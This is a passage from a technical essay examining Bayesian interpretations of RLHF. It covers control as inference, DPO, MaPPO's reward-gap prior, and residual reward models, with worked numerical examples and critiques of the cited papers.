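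With a larger $\beta$, the target might give nonsense a probability of 0.1 and each good answer 0.45. The divergence would then be 0.80 for the narrow policy and 0.04 for the broad one, so training would favour the broad policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the general result that a small $\beta$ pushes training towards narrow policies when the network cannot reach the target. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, would favour covering both answers, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that this requires samples from the target, which are usually impractical to obtain.

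### Limits the authors acknowledge

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It takes the reward model as given, although they accept that reward models depend on the choice of labelers and are imperfect proxies that a policy can exploit. It also offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model during RLHF training. The Bayesian description does not explain this either. The formula for the target implies a square root in one simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the target's average reward exceeds the reference model's by exactly $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. However, this result compares finished policies at different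 values of $\beta$. Bai and colleagues followed policies through training, and a half-trained policy need not be the target for any $\beta$.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) distinguishes the mathematical result from the stronger hypothesis that policies trained with RLHF in practice are best seen as conditioned versions of the original model. The mathematical result describes only the optimal policy, so it cannot establish this hypothesis.

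### An event that nobody observes

If the reward is evidence, somebody should have observed something. Korbak and colleagues rely here on control as inference, a framework that treats choosing good actions as a problem of inferring them. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives its standard presentation. The framework introduces a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}$, called optimality, and Korbak and colleagues define its probability as

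$$p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid y) = \exp(r(y))$$

They then update the reference model on the assumption that $\mathcal{O} = 1$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, they require the reward to be negative "for technical reasons". If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them achieves this without changing the differences between them.

In one of their examples, the event is real. If $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $\exp(r(y))$ is that probability, and the posterior describes the reference model's inoffensive texts. A text could have failed this test. The same is true of an example in Korbak's thesis, where a scoring program marks some training texts as good, the language model learns from the texts with their marks, and developers then request text that carries the mark.

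A reward model fitted to preference pairs does not supply such an event. The nearest candidate is that a labeler prefers the response to some fixed comparison response. If the comparison response has a reward of 0, Bradley–Terry gives this event a probability of 0.50 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.88 for C. Updating on it gives a posterior of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, which still favours A, whereas the exponential version gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The two would approximately match only if the comparison response scored far higher than all three, because the logistic function is nearly exponential in its lower tail. The developer would then be updating on a labeler preferring the model's response to a much better one.

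*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) accepts that any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 could define optimality, and uses the exponential because earlier work did. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, call the exponential "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" that became popular because it is mathematically convenient.

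For RLHF, the exponential likelihood at least reproduces the KL-penalised objective exactly. But another likelihood would have led to another objective, so it is hard to claim, as Korbak and colleagues do, that the Bayesian view derives this objective from first principles. The derivation needs an independent reason for choosing the exponential.

### Counting the same evidence many times

Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in their derivation and note that other values can be absorbed into the reward. This is algebraically valid, but it obscures how strong the evidence is assumed to be. Since $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $\exp(r)$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 has the same effect as updating on $\exp(r)$ ten times. Ten updates would be reasonable with ten independent sources of evidence, but with one reward model they count the same evidence ten times.

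This prior's influence also doesn't shrink as preference data accumulate. If two reward models give identical scores, they produce the same target at the same $\beta$, even if one was fitted to a thousand preference pairs and the other to a million. So $\beta$ controls how far the policy should move, but it doesn't measure how much has been learned about people's preferences.

### What the posterior is about

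In the example with $\beta = 1$, the posterior gives C a probability of 0.34, which means that the policy writes C about a third of the time. It does not mean that C has a 34% chance of being the best response, since the calculation treats the reward model's scores as correct and C has the highest score. Similarly, the reference model's 0.60 for A is how often it writes A, which may be a bland answer that is common on the internet.

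The reference model is a proper probability distribution, but its spread describes the variety of its responses rather than anyone's uncertainty about which ones are good. It is also not fully independent of the evidence. Developers usually train it before they collect the preference labels, but they often build the reward model from the same instruction-following model, so the two may share some errors.

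Korbak defends this prior on other grounds. He argues that nobody can be sure of having the right reward function, and that human text contains much implicit information about what people want. Staying close to that text could keep a model's behaviour understandable and prevent actions that no human would consider. He also acknowledges that the text contains human biases. On his argument, the reference probabilities are some evidence about what is good, but only to the extent that people tend to write things they would approve of.

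### A score with no uncertainty

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, criticise control as inference for ignoring uncertainty about rewards. In a version of their main example with ten actions, an agent repeatedly chooses one. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The other eight give 0.999. The second action therefore has a 50% chance of being the best, while the last eight have no chance.

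Control as inference replaces the unknown payoff with its average, which is 0. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior over actions, the second action gets a probability of 0.04, and the eight actions that cannot be best together get 0.85. Trying the second action once would reveal the unknown payoff, but the agent rarely tries it. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the agent's expected losses grow at least in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, loses 2 units on average, regardless of the number of actions.

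They also describe a fix called K-learning, which averages the exponentiated payoff over the agent's uncertainty instead of exponentiating the average payoff. For the second action this gives $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2$, or about 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the first, so the uncertain action becomes the most probable.

Tarbouriech and colleagues show how much a real posterior over optimal behaviour can differ from the stipulated one. In their example, an agent must move right at every step of a long chain to discover whether the final reward is good or bad. Under control as inference, the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the chain, whereas an agent that samples from the real posterior needs two on average. Moving right makes sense only if the final reward is good, so once the agent has started it keeps going.

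These exploration failures do not transfer directly to RLHF, because a developer can get a score for any response at any time. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that control as inference works well where exploration is easy. But RLHF treats an estimated reward as if it were known. A score of 2 on a familiar kind of response has the same effect as a score of 2 on a kind that no labeler ever saw. K-learning would not help, because it favours uncertain options. That is useful for an agent that will discover its mistake, but a frozen reward model will repeat the same overestimate every time.

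### Updating on a loss instead of a likelihood

There is a good reply to the complaint about the invented event. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that rational updating doesn't require a likelihood. If $\theta$ is the median of a population, for instance, one can connect it to an observation $x$ through a loss such as $|\theta - x|$. Beliefs about $\theta$ then change according to

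$$p(\theta \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-w\, l(\theta, x)\big)\; p(\theta)$$

where $w$ is a positive number that sets the weight of the loss. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $w$ is 1.

They start from the idea that new beliefs should balance the expected loss against some measure of distance from the prior. They also require the result to be the same whether observations arrive together or one at a time, and prove that the distance must then be the KL divergence. If $\theta$ is a response, $l$ is the negative reward and $w$ is $1/\beta$, this balance is the KL-penalised objective. The information doesn't have to come from a random event. In their example, an expert declares that $\theta$ is close to 0, which one could represent by a loss of $\theta^2$. A reward model's scores could enter in the same way, without an optimality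 variable.

The consistency requirement also applies in practice. Updating the reference model on a reward for helpfulness and then on one for harmlessness gives the same target as updating once on their sum. Korbak describes alignment as a series of such updates, each using the previous posterior as its prior. A language model can serve as the prior because it is a whole distribution rather than a single best guess. But if both rewards came from the same labels, updating on both would count those labels twice.

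The reply does not determine the scale. Bissiri and colleagues admit that a general loss can be multiplied by an arbitrary factor, and they offer several ways to choose $w$ without recommending one. Two of these are deciding how many observations the prior is worth and making posterior intervals agree with conventional confidence intervals. Neither is easy to apply to RLHF, since a reference model isn't worth any obvious number of observations and there is no true response for an interval to contain.

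A third method chooses $\beta$ so that the average loss under the prior equals the average penalty for departing from the prior's most probable value. For the three responses above, this gives a $\beta$ of about 3.9 and target probabilities of 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. A principle can therefore set the scale, but someone still has to justify the choice of principle.

A more basic difficulty is that the two kinds of update have different aims. In Bissiri and colleagues' framework, beliefs should concentrate on the best value of $\theta$ as evidence accumulates. If the unknown in RLHF were the best response, beliefs should concentrate on that response too, and the collapse that the KL penalty prevents would be the right outcome. Developers who want varied responses are therefore not asking for a belief about which response is best. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*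 (2026) makes a similar distinction. It constructs a posterior over altered inputs that would have changed a model's decision, and notes that the known guarantees for generalised Bayesian updating concern parameters and may not apply to such a posterior.

### Either factor could be the prior

Multiplication gives the same result in either order. One can normalise $\exp(r/\beta)$ to get a distribution of its own, call this the prior and let the reference model provide the likelihood. At $\beta = 1$, the numbers are:

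| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rewards, exponentiated and normalised | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Product, normalised | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The last row is the same whichever of the other two is the prior. (If responses can be of unlimited length, the exponentiated rewards may add up to infinity, but a limit on length avoids this.)

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience about how organisms perceive and act, puts value in the prior by describing an agent as expecting the observations it prefers and acting to bring them about. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare this with control as inference, which puts value in the likelihood. They find that the choice matters when an agent has to infer hidden states from observations. Active inference then gives the agent a reason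 to seek informative observations, while control as inference only encourages it to act more randomly. Both choices give the same policy for a single response when the target distribution is just the product of two factors.

Deciding which factor is the prior therefore requires information from outside the formula, such as which component came first. Usually, the reference model exists before anyone collects preference labels, which supports Korbak and colleagues' reading. But when a developer uses an existing reward model to train a newer language model, the reward model came first.

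## MaPPO: reward scores in the prior's place

A developer who trains a new language model with an existing reward model seems to have a prior already. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The method, Maximum a Posteriori Preference Optimization, trains a policy on preference pairs and uses a reward model's scores to set how strongly training penalizes each rejected response. Lan and colleagues describe the scores as prior knowledge and the result as a MAP estimate.

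### Direct Preference Optimization

MaPPO changes one term in the loss of an older method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). With DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy on the preference pairs directly, without fitting a reward model first. They start from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the total, $Z$. Solving it for the reward gives

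$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function, and its own probabilities reveal that function apart from the term with $Z(x)$. This term looks like a problem, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. The loss for a pair then needs nothing except the two models' probabilities:

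$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are their implicit rewards. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

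Like ordinary reward-model training, DPO is a maximum likelihood fit, but with the rewards written in terms of the policy. Each training step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal weight. That weight is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the margin in favor of the preferred response grows.

### Where the probability goes

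The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards, so a policy can reduce it while making the winner less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that driving the loser's probability towards zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the winner. In their illustration, the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1. Suppose one policy lowers the winner to 0.2 and the loser to 0.001, while another raises the winner to 0.8 and keeps the loser at 0.1. The difference in implicit reward is $3.9\beta$ for the first policy and only $0.7\beta$ for the second. The first policy therefore has the lower DPO loss, even though it halves the winner's probability and gives about 80% of its own probability to responses that nobody compared.

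Something like this happens in real training, though not always. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small language model, Pythia-410M, with DPO. The winners' log-probability fell by 11.9 on average and the losers' by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.9. Researchers call this squeezing, because the policy shifts probability out of most responses and into those it already favoured. With LLaMA-7B on the same dataset, the winners' log-probability barely changed.

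Similar wording within a pair is part of the cause. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, quote a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The winner is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the loser is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". A training step that makes the loser less likely tends to make the winner less likely too. For a Llama 3 model, they calculated that this would happen in 71% of the test pairs.

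Lan and colleagues attribute the problem to maximum likelihood, which they think reduces each pair to an oversimplified yes-or-no classification. In their example, a model solves an algebra problem correctly twice, and a reward model scores the solutions 0.93 and 0.90. DPO penalizes the second solution as strongly as it would penalize nonsense. After DPO training, a pair of the model's solutions scored 0.87 and 0.43, the second lower because it rambled, compared with 0.94 and 0.88 after MaPPO training.

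### Deriving the loss

Lan and colleagues use the gap $\Delta$, the reward model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser, to tell near-ties from clear wins. They first pass each raw score through the logistic function, so the scores and the gap lie between 0 and 1. The gap is a fixed number for each pair, while the rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the unknowns, which the policy will express through its probabilities.

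Under Bradley–Terry, the likelihood of the label is

$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}$$

Lan and colleagues multiply it by the following function, which they call the prior:

$$\frac{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}{e^{r_w} + e^{\Delta r_l}}$$

The prior's numerator cancels the likelihood's denominator and leaves

$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{\Delta r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - \Delta\, r_l)$$

The last step is to take the negative logarithm and put the implicit rewards in place of $r_w$ and $r_l$:

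$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \Delta\, \hat r_l)$$

This is DPO's loss with the loser's term multiplied by the gap. When the gap is 0.03, as for the two algebra solutions, the push against the loser is 3% as strong as the push for the winner.

The substitution hides the assumption that a leftover term can be dropped. In DPO, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In $r_w - \Delta r_l$ the second copy is multiplied by $\Delta$, so $(1-\Delta)\beta\log Z(x)$ remains, and MaPPO's loss leaves it out. One can justify this by picking, among the reward functions that make the same Bradley–Terry predictions, the one for which the term is zero. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such a choice exists under mild assumptions, but their method's predictions did not depend on making it. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a separate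 weight for each token of the rejected response, concedes that the rejected response's term, once weighted this way, no longer has the form that DPO's derivation requires, and presents the weights simply as weights.

### Is the factor a prior?

If the winner's reward is 0, the loser's reward is 2 and the gap is 0.1, the factor is $(1 + 7.39)/(1 + 1.22)$, or about 3.8. That is too large for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. A probability density can exceed 1, but the area under it must be finite so that it can be rescaled to 1. The area here is infinite because, with the winner's reward still at 0, the factor approaches 1 as the loser's reward falls and grows without limit as the loser's reward rises, reaching about 5,900 when that reward is 10.

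Jaynes, whom Lan and colleagues cite on priors, also accepted priors with infinite area under the curve, as long as a few observations would turn them into proper distributions. Here the product of factor and likelihood, $\sigma(r_w - \Delta r_l)$, doesn't become a proper distribution, because it stays close to 1 over an unlimited range of rewards. Each prompt in MaPPO's experiments contributes only one pair, so there are no further comparisons of the same responses to narrow it down.

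The shape of the factor is odd for another reason. It is largest where the loser's reward is far above the winner's, even though the reward model rated the winner slightly higher. A Gaussian prior centred on the reward model's estimate would be largest where the rewards match that estimate. MaPPO's factor works by cancelling part of the likelihood, and by itself it does not represent a recognisable belief about the rewards.

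It also distinguishes between rewards that are equivalent under Bradley–Terry. Subtracting 2 from both rewards in the example lowers the factor from 3.8 to 1.0, and adding 2 raises it to 7.0. The likelihood of the label is 0.12 in all three cases. A prior may favour some values over others that fit the data equally well, but there should be a reason for the preference. Here the preference comes from an arbitrary choice of zero on the reward scale.

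A prior should also be the same whichever response wins, because it is supposed to be set before anyone sees the label. But if responses A and B have rewards of 0 and 2, the factor is 3.8 when A wins and 1.0 when B wins. The factor depends on the label, as a likelihood does, but it can't be part of the likelihood either, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins would then be 0.45 and 0.88, which add up to 1.33. Gelman and Shalizi ask only that a prior be an assumption one can check. They would want to check it by simulating labels from the model and comparing them with real ones, which is impossible when the probabilities add up to more than 1.

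Finally, the factor's influence doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. Suppose ten labelers compare the same two responses and all prefer A. An ordinary prior on the two rewards would enter the calculation once, against ten labels. MaPPO's factor enters ten times, once with each label, so the total loss is ten times the loss from a single label, and the same policy minimizes it. Repeating the factor is easier to justify across different pairs, because a new pair usually brings two new responses with unknown rewards, and a prior over those would be a new factor too. But the policy is a single network, and a prior on its weights would matter less as pairs accumulated.

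Lan and colleagues say they chose this function because it resembles a widely used prior and the softmax formula, and because it gives a very clean result. They say other functions would be acceptable but harder to compute with. A score gap of 0.1 does not imply this function or rule out others, so it is not what Jaynes called testable information about the rewards.

The same algebra can present almost any change to a loss as a prior. One exponentiates the negative of each loss, divides the new result by the old, and calls the ratio a prior. MaPPO's factor is exactly this ratio for its own loss and DPO's. Lan and colleagues also apply the gap to IPO, a related method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target. They again multiply the loser's term by the gap, and it helps, although the factor they derived for Bradley–Terry does not turn IPO's original squared loss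 into the modified one.

MaPPO has a more defensible Bayesian reading. Bissiri and colleagues showed that one can update beliefs with a loss instead of a likelihood, and MaPPO's loss could be used this way. The gap in reward scores would then be part of the evidence and determine how much weight each rejection gets, and the prior would be whatever else the analyst believed about the rewards.

### What the loss asks for

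When the gap is 1, the factor equals 1 for all rewards, and MaPPO is the same as DPO. A maximally confident reward model therefore gives a flat prior, the opposite of what we would expect from prior knowledge.

When the gap is 0, the losing response drops out of the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(r_w)$. Training then raises the probability of the labelled winner and ignores the other response, even though equal scores should mean that the two are equally good. Averaging the DPO losses for the two possible labels would express a tie, because that average is lowest when the implicit rewards are equal. MaPPO's treatment of near-ties is closer to ordinary supervised training on one of the two responses. This does little harm if both are good, like the algebra solutions, but if both are bad, it still makes one of them more probable.

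For any gap above 0, the loss still has no minimum at finite rewards, because it keeps falling as the winner's reward rises or the loser's falls. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, a gap of 0.1 makes the loss lower for doubling the winner's probability than for halving it and cutting the loser's to 0.001. But if the policy that halves the winner's probability pushes the loser's below about one in ten million, it has the lower loss again. With a small gap, the loser's probability has to fall much further before this happens, and training may well stop first.

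Lan and colleagues also set the gradient of the loss to zero and conclude that, at the optimum, the winner's log-probability equals the gap times the loser's plus a constant. They describe this relationship as bounded and calibrated. But their argument only matches the slopes of the two log-probabilities at a single setting of the weights, which does not determine their values. And if the policy can change the two implicit rewards freely, the gradient is never zero. Their other theoretical result bounds how fast the gradient can change. The bound is proportional to $1+\Delta$ for MaPPO and to 2 for DPO, but replacing the gap $\Delta$ with any constant below 1 would also improve on DPO's bound.

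### One reward model in two roles

The experiments use scores from a publicly available reward model instead of human labels for training. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, the policy writes eight responses, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner, the lowest-scoring becomes the loser, and the gap is the difference between their scores. In the offline version, the initial model writes all the responses before training. In the iterative version, training runs in three rounds, and in each round the current policy writes new responses for a third of the prompts.

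In these experiments, the label and the gap therefore come from the same scores. The label records which score was higher, and the gap records by how much. Someone who knew the scores could work out the label, so by Bayes' rule the label gives them no new evidence for updating the supposed prior.

The gap between the reward scores restores information that the labels discard. A pair scored 0.93 and 0.90 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.93 and 0.20, so DPO treats the two pairs identically, while MaPPO also uses the size of the gap. This is sensible, and it adds almost no computing time because the scores already exist. Lan and colleagues measured 14 seconds of training and 39 seconds of scoring per batch both with and without the gap.

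However, the restored information depends on a convention. A Bradley–Terry reward model determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant changes the gap between two scores once they pass through the logistic function. Raw scores of 1 and −1 give a gap of 0.46. Raw scores of 4 and 2 express the same preference, 88% to 12%, but give a gap of 0.10. A prompt on which the reward model happens to score everything highly will therefore seem to be full of near-ties. MaPPO has no additional setting for a developer to tune, but only because the scale of the reward model's scores already determines the size of the gaps.

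If people had labeled the pairs, the reward model would be a second source of information, at least where it had not learned from the same labels. Its scores could support a labeler's choice, cast doubt on it, or contradict it. Suppose a labeler prefers A, but the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.7. The gap is −0.3, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_A + 0.3\,r_B)$, which falls when either response becomes more likely. A method that combined two sources would need a better way to handle such conflicts. They don't arise when one model provides both the label and the gap, because the gap cannot then be negative.

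### How well it works

Policies trained with the gap did better than DPO's on most tests. Lan and colleagues trained seven open models. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 questions with reference answers, and the results are adjusted for length. Arena-Hard works in much the same way with 500 technical problems. The table gives win rates after offline training.

| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
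|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.2 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.8 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are between 1.0 and 1.7 points, so only the smallest model's gain could easily be due to chance. With iterative training, MaPPO gained between 2 and 16 points on AlpacaEval and improved Arena-Hard for every model except the 3B one, which lost 0.8 points. Scores on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, changed little for most models. Longer answers do not explain the gains, since the 7B model's answers became slightly shorter on average. The gap also limited a loss in mathematics. Offline DPO lowered the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school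 mathematics problems, from 81.7 to 71.3, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1.

People also preferred MaPPO's answers. Lan and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and showed the 7B models' answers for each prompt to five raters. Most raters preferred MaPPO's answer on 59.4% of the prompts and DPO's on 40.6%, with a margin of error of 3 points. However, taking the majority magnifies small preferences. If each rater independently favoured MaPPO's answer 55% of the time, most raters would favour it on about 59% of the prompts.

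When GPT-4.1 compared the two policies' answers directly, the gap was smaller. MaPPO's 7B model won 52.9% of the time, which is weak evidence on its own because the standard error was 1.7 points. The other three sizes tested won between 52.7% and 53.7% of the time, each more than two standard errors above 50%. The 13.7-point gain on Arena-Hard therefore overstates how often someone choosing between the two policies' answers would notice a difference, though the two evaluations may also have used different prompts.

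The clearest evidence concerns squeezing. Lan and colleagues counted how often both the winner and the loser in held-out pairs became less likely than under the initial model. For pairs with a gap of at most 0.1, this happened 75.9% of the time after DPO and 22.6% after MaPPO. The figures were 55.4% and 15.5% for gaps between 0.1 and 0.3, and 11.0% and 8.2% for gaps between 0.3 and 0.5. For the pairs with the smallest gaps, the winner's average log-probability per token fell by 0.18 under DPO and rose by 0.03 under MaPPO.

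Lan and colleagues also report that, before training, MaPPO reduces the gradient against the loser by 94.4% for near-ties and 23.5% for the largest gaps. If the initial policy was also the reference model, as is usual, all implicit rewards were zero and the reduction is one minus the gap. These reductions confirm that the code multiplies by the gap, while the squeezing rates show how this affects a trained policy.

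### Is it the reward model's knowledge?

These results show that the modified loss works better than DPO, but not whether the improvement comes from the reward model's scores for each pair. Reducing the push against all rejected responses, regardless of their scores, might have had much the same effect.

One comparison suggests that having the scores is not enough. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) also uses the reward model's gap, but as a target that the difference between the policy's implicit rewards is trained to match. With the same 7B model, prompts and reward model, offline RPO scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval and 46.2 on Arena-Hard, barely above DPO, while MaPPO scored 38.2 and 59.2. With iterative training, RPO improved to 34.8 and 56.7, against MaPPO's 39.1 and 61.6. The small offline gain over DPO fits with *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which lists DPO and a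 version of RPO among the better offline methods for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues reasonably conclude that how the information enters the objective matters, but this weakens the case for explaining MaPPO's success by its prior knowledge, since RPO used the same information.

Lan and colleagues also tried four reward models, including a poor one that ranked sixth from the bottom on a public leaderboard. With the poor model, iterative DPO raised the 7B policy's AlpacaEval score from 27.0 to 27.8, while MaPPO raised it to 29.8. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 42.9 before training, 43.5 after DPO and 48.4 after MaPPO. They conclude that the method is robust to different prior signals. But if bad scores also help, the improvement may not come from the information in the scores. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because the poor reward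 model also chose the winners and losers. Taking the labels from a good reward model and the score gaps from a poor one would be more informative.

Lan and colleagues vary the reward model instead of the prior, and they justify this with a two-part proposition. First, if another prior only replaces the gap with a different number, $\alpha$, the resulting loss is MaPPO's loss with $\alpha$ as the gap, which is true by substitution. Second, if $\alpha$ has the form $T(s_w) - T(s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the reward model's scores and $T$ is some function, then changing the prior is the same as keeping it and transforming the scores by $T$. For example, squaring scores of 0.93 and 0.90 gives 0.86 and 0.81, which widens the gap from 0.03 to 0.05. Testing several reward models therefore explores some of the possible designs.

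The proposition is correct, but it covers only priors that act by multiplying the loser's term by a single number, which a Gaussian prior on the rewards would not do. It also shows that the reward model affects the policy only through this number, since two priors that produce the same number for every pair have the same effect on training. Its second part leaves out the simplest alternative, a constant such as 0.5. No function $T$ can make $T(s_w) - T(s_l)$ equal 0.5 for all scores, because the difference is 0 whenever the scores are equal.

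Lan and colleagues report no runs that replaced the reward gaps with a constant or shuffled them so that each pair received another pair's gap. A constant equal to the average gap would soften the push against every losing response by the same amount. Shuffling would keep the variation but remove its connection to the pairs. If either did as well as MaPPO, the reward model's estimate of how close each pair was would have contributed little. If MaPPO beat both, the gaps would contain useful information about particular pairs.

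Yang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing one. Their method, DPO-Shift, has the same loss as MaPPO but with a constant or a fixed schedule instead of the gap, and it uses no reward model. Constants below 1 made winners more likely, but the policy separated winners from losers somewhat less well. Benchmark gains were small and mixed. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, a Llama 3 model scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with a constant of 0.9, and 6.12 with a constant of 0.5. For a Qwen 2 model, no constant beat DPO's 6.88, but a schedule rising from 0.95 to 1 reached 7.04.

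This is at most weak evidence that softening alone cannot explain MaPPO's larger gains, because Yang and colleagues used different pairs and MaPPO's own gains were smallest on MT-Bench.

Mouiche and Bahi found that a weight can vary usefully from pair to pair without a reward model. Their weight, called a gate, is computed from the policy's own probabilities and shrinks when the loser is already very unlikely. On Pythia-410M, DPO lowered the winners' log-probability by 11.9 and DPO-Shift lowered it by 10.6, while the gate raised it by about 1.2. They argue that a weaker push against the loser drags the winner down less, and that it also slows the growth of the margin, so the push in favour of the winner lasts longer. Both explanations apply equally to MaPPO's gap. Their evidence on answer quality is limited to 30 prompts per comparison, but their results on squeezing show that a well-placed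 weight can help without prior knowledge of which response is better.

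## A reward model as an informed starting point

A Gaussian prior centred on a reward model's estimate would avoid most of the faults of MaPPO's factor. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) bases a robotics method on such a prior.

### A given reward and a learned correction

Their robots learn from comparisons. A person or a program looks at two short stretches of movement, each 50 steps long, and picks the better one. Every step has a reward, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the two totals. Learning a reward function this way from nothing can take thousands of comparisons, so Cao and colleagues assume that the developer already has a rough one, $r^0$. They keep it frozen and train a network to supply a correction, $r'$:

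$$r = r^0 + r'$$

They justify this as MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior on $r$, centred at $r^0$ with standard deviation $s$. Since $r - r^0$ is the correction, this means maximising

$$\log p(D \mid r) \;-\; \frac{(r')^2}{2s^2}$$

Flipping the signs gives the Bradley–Terry loss plus a squared penalty. The penalty is like the one that pulled the Toronto temperature estimate towards 0 °C, except that it pulls towards the given reward function.

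The derivation has a small error that would matter if anyone used the formula as written. Bayes' rule adds up the log-probabilities of all the labels, but the training loss averages them, and Cao and colleagues replace the sum with the average without also dividing the penalty by the number of labels. With an averaged loss, a fixed penalty has the same relative weight after ten thousand labels as after ten, so the prior's influence doesn't fade as labels are added.

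### One vote and two widths

Suppose a reward model scores response A 0.04 above response B, which is nearly a tie, and one labeler then prefers A. Put a Gaussian prior on the reward gap $g$, centred at 0.04. The MAP estimate is the gap that satisfies

$$g - 0.04 = s^2\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

The left side, which is how far the vote moves the estimate, depends heavily on $s$. The table also shows what happens if more labelers compare the same two responses and 70% of them prefer A.

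| Votes for A | MLE | MAP, s = 1 | MAP, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.43 | 0.045 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Both priors keep the estimate finite after one vote, and both lose influence as votes accumulate. But they differ greatly in strength. With $s = 1$, the developer is 95% sure only that between 13% and 88% of labelers would prefer A. With $s = 0.1$, the range is 46% to 56%. Under this narrower prior, it would take 100 votes for A and none for B to move the estimate as far as one vote for A moves it under the wider prior.

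The reward model supplied only the 0.04, so somebody has to choose the width and justify it. They could do this by collecting labels on fresh pairs and measuring how far people's preferences usually are from the reward model's predictions. This is Robbins's idea of estimating a prior from many parallel cases, and it is subject to Efron's condition that those cases be relevant to the one at hand.

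### A bound in place of the penalty

Cao and colleagues do not choose a width either, because their implementation drops the penalty. Their correction network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. In Bayesian terms, this replaces the bell curve with a flat prior on the interval from $r^0 - 1$ to $r^0 + 1$ and rules out everything beyond it. If the rewards of A and B could each move by up to 1, a single vote for A would raise the MAP gap to its maximum of 2.04, and further votes could not increase it.

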